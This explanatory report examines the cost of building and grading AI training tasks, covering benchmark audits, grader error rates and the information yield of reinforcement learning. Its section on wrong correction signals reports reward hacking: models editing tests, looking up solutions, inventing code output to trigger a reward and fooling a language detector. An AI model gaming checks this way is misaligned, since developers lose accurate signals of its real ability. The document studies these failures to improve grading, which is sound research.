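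A reviewer who doesn't know a task's background can take far longer than one who does. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) compared outside contractors with the maintainers of a code repository at METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do. The contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix the same problems. One fix took a maintainer 5 minutes and a contractor 81. Contractors also needed 8 minutes to score a solution, against 3.5 for maintainers, and agreed with one another much less. The comparison covers only a handful of problems, but it suggests that hiring reviewers at a lower wage can easily cost more overall. The extra cost probably grows with task length, since longer tasks usually have more background to learn.

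### Checking that a person can do the task

The most thorough check is to have somebody do the whole task from scratch. METR does this to find out how long its tasks take people. Kwa and colleagues report more than 800 attempts, totaling 2,529 hours. Of these, 249 attempts were at tasks that take only seconds, so nearly all the time went into the other 558. Of those 558, 286 succeeded, which works out to almost nine hours of paid work per success.

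A METR researcher wrote in the discussion under *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* that METR had spent over $150,000 on these attempts. That works out to about $59 an hour and $520 per success. The researcher added that METR had made as few tasks as it could because creating good ones from scratch was so expensive.

On the longer tasks, the success rate was often below 50%, partly because of how METR paid its contractors. Bonuses for finishing and for speed gave them a reason to give up early on a hard task and move to one where they expected to earn more. The low success rate is therefore weak evidence that the tasks themselves were faulty, but it still raised the cost because METR also paid for failed attempts.

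METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) describes a set of 228 tasks, of which 31 would take a person eight hours or more. METR had measured human times for only five of those 31 and estimated the rest.

*Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper*, written by a task contributor, describes how estimates of task length can go badly wrong. METR required the contributor to recruit a tester, and both earned more if the tester reported more hours. Nobody completed the task under METR's supervision, so METR relied mainly on the tester's figure. Its dataset listed the easy version at 18 hours and the hard version at 10. Both people may have been honest, but the case suggests that developers may accept lower quality when proper checking becomes too expensive.

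### How many drafts survive

The share of tasks that survive review varies widely, and length doesn't seem to be the main reason. The lowest rate comes from SWE-bench, a benchmark of bug fixes from GitHub, most of which would take an experienced engineer less than an hour. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) reports that 93 software developers examined 1,699 of these tasks, with three people labelling each, and rejected 68.3%. In one rejected task, the tests required a warning with exact wording that the instructions never mentioned.

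The drafts cost almost nothing because programmers had already written the code and tests for their own purposes. But each draft was reviewed three times and only 31.7% survived, so each usable task required 9.5 reviews on average. OpenAI doesn't report how long the reviews took or how much the reviewers were paid. If a review took half an hour at $105 an hour, checking would have cost about $500 per usable task. One reviewer's objection was enough to reject a draft, and OpenAI acknowledges that this probably removed some good ones.

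Experts who write questions for the purpose do only somewhat better. GPQA is a set of 448 graduate-level questions in biology, physics and chemistry. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) describes GPQA's strictest subset, which keeps a question only if both expert checkers answered correctly and most skilled non-experts failed. The non-experts spent over 30 minutes per question on average and could search the web. Only 198 of the 448 questions, or 44%, met this standard.

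Flaws can also escape the first round of checks. Expert mathematicians had vetted the FrontierMath benchmark, but 42% of its problems contained errors. Epoch AI corrected 135 problems and removed another 12 in June 2026. For Time Horizon 1.1, METR removed 15 of its original 170 tasks and changed the definitions of 40 more, usually because the instructions were confusing, the scoring was faulty or models could cheat.

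Epoch AI and METR repaired most of their faulty tasks, and OpenAI had GDPval's tasks revised between reviews. Repair makes sense for long tasks because discarding one wastes many hours of work. It also explains how the share of tasks that survive can stay far above 3%. But repairs take authors' and reviewers' time, so the survival rate doesn't capture the full cost of faulty tasks. On this evidence, it is a reasonable default to assume that cost grows in proportion to length for tasks of up to about a day. There is hardly any data on longer tasks.

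### The moving target

A task also has to be hard enough for the model being trained, since a model learns nothing from a task it always solves. Each new model release makes some existing tasks useless and raises the skill needed to write new ones. In the formula, fewer drafts are usable, task writers need more hours per draft, and their wages may rise as fewer people qualify.

Bogdan Grechuk, a mathematician at the University of Leicester, writes problems for Surge AI. In an interview on Surge AI's website, from when GPT-5 was among the best models, he presented a problem that all the leading models got wrong. They tried to find the answer by brute-force computer search instead of working out the underlying mathematics. GPT-5 solved it once Grechuk supplied the steps of the right method.

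By the second half of 2026, such problems had become much harder to find. Dagens PS's *Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI*, a Swedish article on what experts earn from AI training, reports that Grechuk writes problems he is convinced no model will solve for two years, then gives them to the latest version of ChatGPT and gets the answer within half an hour. If such a problem took two working days to write, about $1,700 of labour would have produced nothing that could train that model.

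To get problems for FrontierMath's hardest tier, Epoch AI offered mathematicians $7,500 in spring 2025 for each one that OpenAI's o4-mini couldn't solve, according to Scientific American's *At Secret Math Meeting, Researchers Struggle to Outsmart AI*. It brought 30 of them together for two days, and they found 10 such problems. Assuming eight-hour days, that is 48 hours of work per problem, or about $5,000 at $105 an hour. The prize was at least 7.5 times what the earlier advertisements had offered, partly because Epoch AI wanted harder problems and partly because the model had improved.

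AI models soon solved even some of the hardest problems. Bartosz Naskręcki, a mathematician in Poznań, had developed one FrontierMath problem over about 20 years, and its solution filled 13 pages. In March 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 solved it once in 11 attempts, according to NDTV's *"Deeply Impressed": Polish Researcher Stunned After AI Cracks 20-Year Math Problem*. In October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts of new mathematics by an internal model that had tried about 4,000 problems. Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* puts the average computing time at about three hours per solution.

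Epoch AI responded to such progress by turning to problems that nobody has solved. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* describes a new benchmark, launched in July 2026, that pairs each open problem with a program that can check a solution. The problem's author no longer has to be better than the model, which removes the worst part of keeping up with improving models. But someone has to choose the problem and write the checker, and Epoch AI's main cost is still paying mathematicians. The approach also works only when a computer can check the answer, usually because the problem asks for a specific mathematical object. Epoch AI guesses that between 10% and 40% of its problems have no solution that a model could find.

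These examples somewhat overstate the difficulty of making training tasks, because they were written for benchmarks, which need tasks that today's models fail. A developer wants training tasks that the model sometimes solves. Naskręcki's problem, which was solved in one of 11 attempts, was no longer safe to use as a test, but it might have been a very good training task for GPT-5.4.

### How fast the cost of a hard task rises

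The rising limit of what models can do is easier to measure in software, where researchers track the length of tasks that models can complete. METR's time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model completes with 50% success. Time Horizon 1.1 reports that it had doubled every 131 days since 2023, or increased about sevenfold per year. If cost grows in proportion to length, the cost of a task at the model's limit also rises about sevenfold per year.

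Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, released in late 2025, had a time horizon of 320 minutes. At $550 per hour of task length, a task of that length would cost about $2,900. By extrapolation, a task at the time horizon reached a year later would take a person about 37 hours and cost about $20,000. Because the later figures are extrapolated and the $550 comes from the illustrative case, only the direction and rough speed of the increase deserve much weight.

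METR has struggled to keep its tasks hard enough for the best models. For Time Horizon 1.1, it more than doubled its number of tasks of eight hours or more, to 31, but its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already calls the new set nearly saturated. By May, the best models had reached a level where measurements above 16 hours were unreliable, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out in November. It added more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than the original ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

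Developers can avoid some of the increase in cost because length isn't the only thing that makes a task hard. GPT-5 had a time horizon of a little over two hours when METR first measured it. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. An author who knows a model's weaknesses can therefore write fairly short tasks that it fails. Kwa and colleagues also found that models did worse on "messier" tasks of the same length, such as those with scarce resources or changing surroundings. But messy tasks are harder to grade automatically, so using them to save on authors may raise the cost of grading.

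### The horizon-length hypothesis

The total bill depends on how many long tasks a model needs as well as on the price of each. An influential argument from 2020 implied that the number could be enormous. Ajeya Cotra, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, wrote a draft report on when developers might be able to afford to train transformative AI, meaning AI that would change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. Cotra estimated the computing needed for training as

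$$\text{training compute} = F \cdot H \cdot K \cdot P^{\alpha}$$

*F* is the computation the model performs per "subjective second", a second of experience from its own point of view. *P* is its number of parameters, and *K* and *α* are constants. *K·P^α* is the number of samples the model must learn from. *H*, the effective horizon length, is the number of subjective seconds of experience each sample requires. Roughly, it is how long the model must run before anyone can tell whether a small change to its parameters made it better or worse.

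For next-word prediction, *H* is very short because every word brings a correction, but it can be much longer for other skills. *Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis*, a write-up of research at Epoch AI, contrasts balancing a pole on your hand, which gives feedback in less than a second, with running a company, which may take months or years to give feedback. These times could differ by as much as eight orders of magnitude, and the formula would raise the computing requirement by the same factor.

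One commenter roughly split Cotra's median estimate into 10¹⁶ operations per subjective second, a horizon of 10⁵ seconds (a little over a day) and 10¹⁴ samples, which multiply to 10³⁵ operations. With a one-second horizon, the total would be only 10³⁰.

The formula concerns computing, but it also has an implication for data. A model that needed 10¹⁴ samples of 10⁵ seconds each would require about 300 billion years of experience. No workforce could write or grade that many day-long tasks, even if the model attempted each one thousands of times. If the hypothesis were literally true, developers could teach long tasks only where a computer supplied both the task and the correction.

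The horizon length hypothesis has some theoretical support. When a long attempt gets a single score at the end, it is hard to tell which actions deserve the credit. Longer attempts make this guess noisier, and averaging out the noise takes proportionally more samples. *Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis* finds the experimental evidence inconclusive.

One objection is that *H* is poorly defined. Cotra defines it through the amount of data a model must process, but the formula uses seconds, and for most skills there is no obvious way to convert between the two. *H* is also difficult to measure by experiment, and *Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis* points out that even world-class teams probably got related measurements wrong. Guessing *H* by thinking about the task instead probably gives too high a number. Someone learning to run a company, for example, doesn't have to wait years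 for every lesson, since a customer may reject a bad offer the same afternoon.

The other objection is that models can learn most of what they need from short tasks. A developer can pretrain a model on text, then train it on tasks that take a few minutes, and add a small number of long tasks at the end. The formula might still hold for each stage, but applying it to all of training with the longest horizon would greatly overestimate the cost.

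Later progress favours this second objection. Kwa and colleagues estimate that time horizons rose about 3,300-fold, from two seconds for GPT-2 (2019) to 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3 (2025). (Their time horizon measures task length by how long a person needs, so it isn't the same as Cotra's *H*.) DeepSeek-R1-Zero's large gain in mathematics took only about 5.3 million scored attempts after ordinary pretraining. Whatever the right value of *H*, models have learned to do much longer tasks without anything like 10¹⁴ long samples.

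Skills learned on easily checked tasks seem to transfer less well to tasks that require judgment. Newsroom America reports that in METR's November 2026 update, models were still worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers may therefore need more long tasks in such fields than they did in software.

Transfer reduces the number of long tasks a developer has to buy, but not the price of each one. At $4,400 each, 10,000 eight-hour tasks would cost $44 million, which a large AI company could easily pay. Ten million would cost $44 billion, more than twice OpenAI's projected spending on research computing for 2026.

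## What happens when the correction signal is wrong?

A grader can reward a bad attempt (a false acceptance) or reject a good one (a false rejection). Both errors waste some of what the developer paid for the task. False acceptances are usually worse, because training makes the model more likely to repeat whatever earned the reward. They do more damage on hard tasks than on easy ones, because good attempts at hard tasks are so rare that mistaken rewards can outnumber deserved ones.

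### How graders go wrong

False rejections often come from graders that are too literal. If the answer on file is "1/2", a checker that compares text may reject "0.5". False acceptances usually come from graders that check too little. A program that crashes on empty input, for example, may still pass if none of the tests include that case.

The more common type of error depends on the grader. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of grader errors. On MATH-500, a set of 500 maths problems, a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones. A language model doing the same job rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones. Software tests can also be too lenient. For 28.5% of the bug-fixing tasks in one sample, an automated attacker found a patch that was known to be wrong but passed the tests.

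Reward hacking exploits false acceptances, and the model doesn't have to plan it. The model's attempts vary at random, and eventually one uses a loophole, such as editing the tests or looking up the solution. That attempt earns a reward, so training makes similar attempts more likely, and these earn rewards too. A false-acceptance rate that looked harmless before training can therefore climb towards 100% during it.

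In January 2026, the people Barber and Denain interviewed still consistently named resistance to reward hacking as the most important quality of a task, although models had become less prone to hacking over the previous year.

### Why harder tasks need cleaner graders

Let *p* be the pass rate, here meaning the true share of attempts that are good. Let *f* be the share of bad attempts that the grader accepts, and *n* the share of good attempts that it rejects. Bad attempts make up 1 − *p* of the total, so mistaken rewards go to (1 − *p*)*f* of all attempts. Deserved rewards go to *p*(1 − *n*). The share of rewarded attempts that are wrong is then

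$$\text{wrong share} = \frac{(1-p)f}{(1-p)f + p(1-n)}$$

Suppose a grader accepts 2% of bad attempts and rejects 10% of good ones. If a model makes 1,000 attempts and half are good, the grader rewards 450 good attempts and 10 bad ones, so about 2% of the rewards are mistakes. If only 3% of the attempts are good, a grader with the same error rates rewards 27 good attempts and about 19 bad ones, so about 42% of the rewards are mistakes.

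| True pass rate | Wrong share if the grader accepts 2% of bad attempts | Wrong share if it accepts 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2% | 0.1% |
| 10% | 17% | 1% |
| 3% | 42% | 3% |
| 1% | 69% | 10% |

Both columns assume that the grader rejects 10% of good attempts. That rate has little effect on the results. At a 3% pass rate, eliminating false rejections would only reduce the share of accepted attempts that are wrong from 42% to 39%. To reduce it to 2%, as on the easy task, the developer would have to cut the false acceptance rate from 2% to about 0.06%, a factor of 32.

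Pass rates this low are common. Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted tasks that the model solves at least 2–3% of the time, so some of the tasks they buy are presumably close to that minimum.

A task the model can't do at all is worse still, because every reward is then a mistake. With a false-acceptance rate of 2%, a group of 16 bad attempts has a 28% chance of containing at least one that the grader accepts. If there is exactly one, the advantage formula scores it as a rare success and gives it +3.87, more than twice the +1.73 that each success earned when 4 of 16 succeeded.

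The share of rewards that go to bad attempts can exaggerate the harm, though. In the example, a good attempt still has a 90% chance of a reward and a bad one only 2%, so training favours good attempts on average. Mistaken rewards probably teach the model little if they go to unrelated errors. They are much more dangerous when the bad attempts they reward share a feature that the model can learn to repeat.

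Graders tend to make more errors as tasks get harder. In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) expect this in programming, where tests for difficult problems are sparser and models write more of the tests. Gupta and Joshi describe a model that checked answers without an answer key. It rejected 0.6% of correct answers to the easiest quarter of problems and 49% of correct answers to the hardest quarter. It also accepted 32% of wrong answers from weaker models and 83% from stronger ones, perhaps because the stronger models' mistakes were more convincing.

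### The SWE-bench Verified audit

A correction signal can be wrong even after careful checking. SWE-bench Verified consists of the 500 bug-fixing tasks that OpenAI kept after its 2024 review. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a second review of 138 of them. In that review, at least six experienced engineers examined each task, and another team confirmed any problem they found.

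At least 59.4% of the 138 tasks had serious flaws, mostly tests that reject correct work. In 35.5%, the tests required details of the original programmer's solution. One test imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name that wasn't in the instructions, so a correct fix that used any other name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that nobody had asked for. One task described a single fault in a mathematical function, but its tests came from a change that had fixed three. A further 5.1% had other problems.

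OpenAI chose these 138 tasks because its o3 model did not consistently solve them in 64 runs, so they were much more likely than average to be faulty. The 59.4% rate therefore can't be extended to the whole benchmark. But 59.4% of 138 is 82 tasks, so at least 16% of the benchmark's 500 tasks have serious flaws, even if the other 362 have none.

Training on such tests would also reward the wrong skill, because the easiest way to pass them is to remember the original fix. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the company's reviewers considered almost impossible. In one case, the tests required a parameter that the instructions did not specify, and the model's reasoning showed that it recalled the parameter from the software's release notes. Rewarding that attempt would strengthen the model's recall of particular projects but do little to improve its ability to fix bugs.

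### Passing the tests and doing the job

Tests can also be correct about what they check but miss much of what people want. METR has compared test results with human review twice.

METR's *Research Update*, from August 2025, tested an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. The tasks had taken the projects' own developers 20 minutes to four hours each, and 1.3 hours on average. METR graded the agent's work with the original developers' tests, which the agent couldn't see. The agent passed 38% of the time, plus or minus 19 percentage points. METR excluded several runs in which the agent found the human solution online.

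METR's staff then reviewed one attempt for each of 15 tasks and asked whether the project could use it without substantial extra work. None qualified, including the four that had passed the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, and one didn't properly do what the task required. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to fix an attempt that had passed. These times are rough guesses by people who hadn't written the original code, and both projects have unusually high standards.

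The second study, published by METR in March 2026, is stronger. Four maintainers of three projects reviewed 296 patches by five AI models, covering 95 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. Most of the patches had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers weren't told who or what had written each patch, and had to decide whether they would accept it into their project.

Maintainers can be inconsistent, so METR also gave them 47 human-written patches that the projects had already accepted. They approved only 68%. METR therefore divided the models' approval rates by 0.68, so that 100% meant doing as well as the human patches. Even after this adjustment, test scores were about 24 percentage points higher than maintainer scores, and roughly half of the patches that passed the tests would not have been accepted.

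If "good" means acceptable to a maintainer, about half of the rewards from these tests would be mistakes. That definition is demanding, since some rejections concerned only style or code quality, which the tests were not meant to measure. The models also could not revise their work after feedback, as a human contributor would, and METR thinks better prompting might fix many of the problems. The result mainly shows that a developer who wants to train models to write maintainable code needs a grader that checks for maintainability.

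The maintainers also reviewed 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 tasks, and found a wrongly rejected patch for only one task. OpenAI deliberately audited tasks that a strong model kept failing, which may explain why its results seem to conflict with this finding. METR's sample was also small and not random, and a patch that fails an unfair test can still be bad.

### How much error training can tolerate

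Rad and colleagues worked out when a model can learn from a grader that makes random errors. A good attempt earns a reward with probability 1 − *n* and a bad one with probability *f*. The difference between the two is

$$J = 1 - n - f$$

If *J* is positive, training moves the model towards good attempts, and grading errors only slow the improvement. If *J* is zero, the rewards contain no information. If *J* is negative, training makes the model worse. A grader that accepts 30% of bad attempts and rejects 30% of good ones has a *J* of 0.4, so in theory the model reaches the same final accuracy as it would with a perfect grader, but takes longer. When Rad and colleagues trained a small model to write Python programs, it improved or got worse depending on the sign of *J*, as predicted.

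The theory assumes unlimited training and errors that don't depend on what an attempt contains. With a fixed training budget, a model that learns more slowly performs worse when training ends. Gupta and Joshi report that in those Python experiments, a *J* of 0.3 led to scores of 14.6 to 16.0, compared with 20.8 for clean rewards. The score of 14.6 came from the run in which most errors were false acceptances.

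Other experiments appear to contradict one another. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye, 2026) found that a moderate rate of random errors did little harm to models. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu and Kang, 2026) found that wrong answer keys caused substantial losses. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) showed that a single loophole can ruin a model.

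| Experiment | Training tasks | What was wrong with the signal | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lv and colleagues, described by Gupta and Joshi | Maths | Reversed rewards on 40% of questions | 72.0% accuracy, against 75.9% with clean rewards |
| Plesner and colleagues | Short Python programs | Reversed scores for 20% of groups of attempts | Within 1 point of clean training |
| Plesner and colleagues | Short Python programs | Reversed scores for 10% of individual attempts | 3.6 points below clean training |
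| Zhu and Kang | Maths | Wrong answer key for every question | 8–10% less accurate than with clean data |
| Zhu and Kang | Database queries | Human errors in 62% of tasks | 5.7–12.1% less accurate than with corrected data |
| Cai and colleagues | Maths | Error rates that depended on the answer's format | 17.6% accuracy, against 20.3% before any training |
| Egashira and colleagues, with scores from Gupta and Joshi | Arithmetic | A reward for any answer containing "python" | 0.6% accuracy, against 85.6% with clean rewards |

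The pattern of errors explains most of the differences. When Plesner and colleagues reversed the scores of a whole group, every advantage in it kept its size but changed sign. If this happens to 20% of groups, 80% push the model in the right direction and 20% in the opposite direction, which leaves 60% of the original push on average. Reversing individual scores instead scrambled the ranking within groups, which did more harm even at half the error rate. The mild results are uncertain because the test had only 90 problems. At 20% noise, the true effect could plausibly range from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

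A wrong answer key is a different kind of error because it consistently rejects the correct answer and accepts one particular wrong answer. In Zhu and Kang's maths experiment, the wrong keys came from the model's own earlier mistakes, so the model already tended to give those answers. It received 149% more reward than it did on clean data, but performed no better than a model rewarded only for putting its answer in the right format.

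Zhu and Kang also explain why earlier work had looked so encouraging. Other researchers had trained a model on supposedly all-wrong answers and got surprisingly good results, but Zhu and Kang rechecked the data and found that at least 16% of those answers were right. Still, "destructive" seems too strong for small amounts of error, since the loss was only about 1.5 points when 10% of the answer keys were wrong.

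Cai and colleagues' result is harder to explain with the simple theory. Their grader accepted 20% of wrong answers and rejected either 5% or 45% of correct ones, depending on the answer's format. Its *J* was therefore never below 0.35, but the model still got worse. When they adjusted the training updates to allow for false rejections, accuracy rose to 31.9%. The same adjustment didn't help when Zhu and Kang tried it on wrong answer keys.

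Egashira and colleagues looked most closely at loopholes. When the word "python" guaranteed a reward, the model learned to write some code and make up its output instead of doing the arithmetic. When the word was "Certainly", the model mostly added it to the start of its normal working. Every answer then earned a reward, so the model stopped improving, but it didn't forget what it had learned. The initial error rate was a poor predictor of the harm, which depended on the behaviour that came with the loophole.

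False rejections were much less harmful. In one run, the grader rejected every answer in English. One model learned to answer in Chinese, and another inserted repetitive words that made the language detector misidentify the language. Both then improved at arithmetic, though later than usual.

*Mirage or Method?* (2025) reports that noisy rewards work better on tasks that suit the model's existing abilities. In an extreme case from Gupta and Joshi's survey, a maths model from Alibaba's Qwen family gained 21.4 points on MATH-500 when trained with random rewards, compared with 29.1 with correct ones. Models from other families gained little or got worse with random rewards. Researchers disagree about the cause, but one explanation is that the Qwen model's earlier training data included many of the test problems.

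This limits how far the reassuring results apply. Of the 46 studies in the survey that trained a model, 44 used a Qwen model, and most of the tasks were mathematical. None trained a model on long tasks with an imperfect grader. Random errors of 10–20% probably lower scores by a few points on tasks that a model already does fairly well, but models often do badly on expensive expert tasks. For errors that a model can learn to trigger, the experiments don't show that any rate is safe.

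### What repair costs

To find false acceptances, someone has to submit bad work to the grader and see what it accepts. For code, machines can do much of this cheaply. Gupta and Joshi describe an automated process that repaired 9 of 11 exploitable coding tasks for $3.60. In another project, developers of graders for tool-using agents cut the rate of successful exploits from 6.5% to 0.8% without lowering the rate of honest success.

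But repairs can introduce new faults. When language models wrote replacement tests, 61.9% of those tests were defective and rejected the reference solution. Even after researchers had trained a model-based grader to resist known tricks, a new search found others that worked 8.75–31% of the time. A developer probably has to repeat this search for each new model, so it is a running cost.

Second solvers, who do the task without seeing the answer, are better at finding false rejections. If the grader rejects a solution that reviewers consider correct, the grader is wrong. At $105 an hour, checking an eight-hour task this way adds at least $840 to the roughly $4,400 cost of making it. The check reveals little about loopholes, because an honest solver doesn't look for them.

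Audits require several people per task. OpenAI's audit of 138 tasks took at least 828 reviews, not counting the second team's checks. If each review took half an hour at $105 an hour, the reviews cost about $43,000, or $315 per task. Zhu and Kang used a lighter procedure for their 600 database tasks. One researcher proposed a correction and a second checked it, and they repeated this until the check succeeded. They corrected 372 tasks and had only two disagreements to resolve.

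Proving that a grader is accurate enough for hard tasks is much more expensive than finding its obvious faults. Zhu and Kang inspected 100 decisions by a model-based checker and found no errors, which shows with 95% confidence that its error rate was below about 3%. By the same reasoning, showing that a grader accepts fewer than 0.06% of bad attempts would require inspecting about 5,000 attempts without finding an error. At ten minutes each, that is more than 800 hours of expert time, or nearly $90,000. A developer might pay this for a checker that grades thousands of tasks, but probably not for one that grades a single task. The result could also go out of date as the model's attempts change during training.

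Another option is to use a trusted but expensive grader for only some training steps. In Egashira and colleagues' experiments, using a perfect grader in one step out of ten was enough to rescue models that had stopped improving, but preventing collapse required using it in one step out of two. A perfect grader costs almost nothing for arithmetic. If experts had to spend an hour grading each attempt in a run as long as DeepSeek-R1-Zero's, grading one step in ten would cost about $56 million, and grading one in two would cost about $280 million.

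Ordinary audits look cheap by comparison. If a model wastes roughly $2,400 of computing on each faulty task, an audit at $315 per task saves money when it prevents that waste in more than about 13% of the tasks examined.

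## How much does a model learn from each correction, and what is a task worth?

A pass-or-fail grade carries very little information, even if it is never wrong. It separates only two outcomes, even when the attempt is thousands of words long, while next-word prediction supplies a correction for every word. This difference helps explain which tasks developers want to buy. Some writers also take it as a sign that reinforcement learning is a very inefficient way to train.

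### Bits per graded attempt

A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. A predictable answer carries less. If a model succeeds in a share *p* of its attempts at a task, each grade carries on average

$$H(p) = -p \log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits. A pass rate of 50% gives 1 bit, the maximum. A pass rate of 3% gives about 0.19 bits, because the grade is nearly always the failure that anyone would have expected.

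Developers compare attempts in groups, and a group is useful only if it contains at least one success and one failure. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, a group of *N* attempts contains both with probability 1 − *p*ᴺ − (1 − *p*)ᴺ.

| Pass rate | Information per grade | Useful groups of 16 | Useful groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 bit | Nearly all | Nearly all |
| 10% | 0.47 bits | 81% | Nearly all |
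| 3% | 0.19 bits | 39% | 86% |
| 1% | 0.08 bits | 15% | 47% |
| 0.1% | 0.01 bits | 2% | 6% |

This fits what several of Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted, which was a minimum pass rate of 2–3%, or at least one success in 64 or 128 attempts. When the pass rate is below about 1%, most groups of 64 attempts contain only failures and are wasted.

But the formula doesn't fully explain how buyers choose tasks. One interviewee suggested discarding a task once the model solves it about 70% of the time, even though a grade at that pass rate carries 0.88 bits, more than four times as much as one at 3%. This is probably because a task's value depends on how much the model can still improve at it. A developer who buys a task at 3% hopes the pass rate will rise through the whole range where grades are informative, and at 70% most of that improvement has already happened. The same interviewee would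 even include some tasks at 0%, because the model may begin to solve them after practising on easier ones.

In *Rollout Pass-Rate Control*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether steering tasks towards a 50% pass rate speeds up training. They trained two of Alibaba's Qwen models to fix software bugs, with eight attempts per task. In ordinary training of the smaller model, only about 26 of the 64 tasks in a batch produced a useful group of attempts. Many of those groups had just one success or one failure in eight, which gives 0.54 bits per grade.

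To fix this, they changed where attempts began. If the model mostly failed at a task, they replayed the opening steps of one of its successful attempts and let it continue. If it mostly succeeded, they replayed the opening steps of a failed attempt instead. The model learned only from the steps it took after the replayed ones. The smaller model matched the ordinary method's best score in 66 hours instead of 133, and the larger one came within measurement error of it in 173 hours instead of 268. They averaged repeated tests of each model but not repeated training runs, so some of the difference may be luck.

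In a similar experiment on maths, making the hard tasks easier sped up training by 13%, while doing both that and making the easy tasks harder sped it up by 92%. Developers may therefore be able to get more use out of the tasks they buy by making them harder when a model has nearly outgrown them.

Standard methods also use the information crudely, applying an attempt's single score equally to every token. *Margin-Guided Token Credit for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) gives the example of a 3,000-token derivation in which the word "Let" gets as much credit as the step that decides the argument. Its method gives more credit to tokens where the model's choice was close. This helped most on problems of intermediate difficulty, by up to 13.8 percentage points when the model had 32 tries at each problem.

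### A millionth as much information

Toby Ord, a philosopher at the University of Oxford, compared the two kinds of training in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025). A model can learn at most about 16 bits from one next-word correction, because that is enough to specify one token from a vocabulary of 50,000 to 100,000. Once the model has learned which tokens are common, about 11 bits remain. For most of pretraining, it can already predict the next token fairly well, and Ord estimates that about 3 bits remain.

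In reinforcement learning, a model gets at most one bit of information from each complete attempt at a task. Ord took 10,000 tokens as a reasonable length for an attempt by the first reasoning models, which gives less than 0.0001 bits per token. For software tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, Ord guessed a million tokens, which gives less than a millionth of a bit per token. Pretraining and reinforcement learning need roughly the same computing per token, so reinforcement learning on these software tasks offers roughly a millionth as much information per unit of computing as pretraining. The ratio gets worse as tasks get longer.

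Ord acknowledges that these figures are upper limits on what a model could learn. They also don't account for what the information is about. The exact wording of a hasty comment on a discussion board contains many bits, but few are useful. A grader can give partial credit, which carries more than one bit, but Ord doubts that a model could extract more than a few useful bits from such a score.

DeepSeek-R1-Zero's training shows that the number of bits is a poor predictor of how much a model improves. Training on 5.3 million pass-or-fail grades raised the model's AIME score about fivefold. Those grades carried at most 5.3 million bits, or about two-thirds of a megabyte. Olmo 3's pretraining text, at 3 bits per token, carried about two terabytes, roughly three million times as much.

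*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), an essay its author labels speculative, offers an explanation. Nearly all the bits in pretraining concern things other than the task, and they drown out the few that matter. A pass-or-fail grade is only one bit, but it is about exactly what the developer wants. If the number of bits were decisive, a model should learn more by imitating its own successful attempts, which gives it a correction at every token, than from the grades alone. According to the essay, it learns less in practice.

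This is a good answer to the claim that reinforcement learning can't work well, but it assumes a perfect grader. The imperfect grader from the previous section accepts 2% of bad attempts and rejects 10% of good ones. At a 3% pass rate, each of its grades gives about 0.12 bits of information about whether the attempt was good, compared with 0.19 bits from a perfect grader.

The essay also accepts that so few bits can move a model only a short distance from what it already does. Nobody could teach a model English with pass-or-fail grades. Developers therefore start with "mid-training", in which the model learns from text that resembles the behaviour they want, until it succeeds often enough for reinforcement learning to work. Even if the grades are cheap, developers also need examples for mid-training, and in fields where people rarely write down how they work, somebody has to produce them.

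Ord hypothesizes that the low information rate will limit the breadth of a model's skills rather than their depth. Like Ngo, Ord points to game-playing systems that became excellent at one game and little else. Pretraining, by contrast, covers thousands of subjects that nobody had specifically in mind, so gains on one test used to come with gains elsewhere. If Ord is right, developers will have to buy tasks for each skill they want, which would cost more than if training on one skill improved others.

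### Would better scores take 10,000 times the computing?

Ord's second argument uses test results instead of information theory. OpenAI had published two charts of how accurately o1, its first reasoning model, answered questions from the AIME competition. One plotted accuracy against the computing used for reinforcement learning, and the other against the computing used to answer the questions. About 100 times more computing for answering raised accuracy from about 20% to 80%, but the same increase for training raised it only from about 33% to 66%. Because the training gain was about half as large, Ord concluded in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* that matching the answering gain through training would take two 100-fold increases, or 10,000 times as much computing.

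Such increases were practical at first because reinforcement learning used so little computing. If it uses 1% as much as pretraining, a tenfold increase raises the combined total by only 9%. If it already uses as much as pretraining, a tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5.

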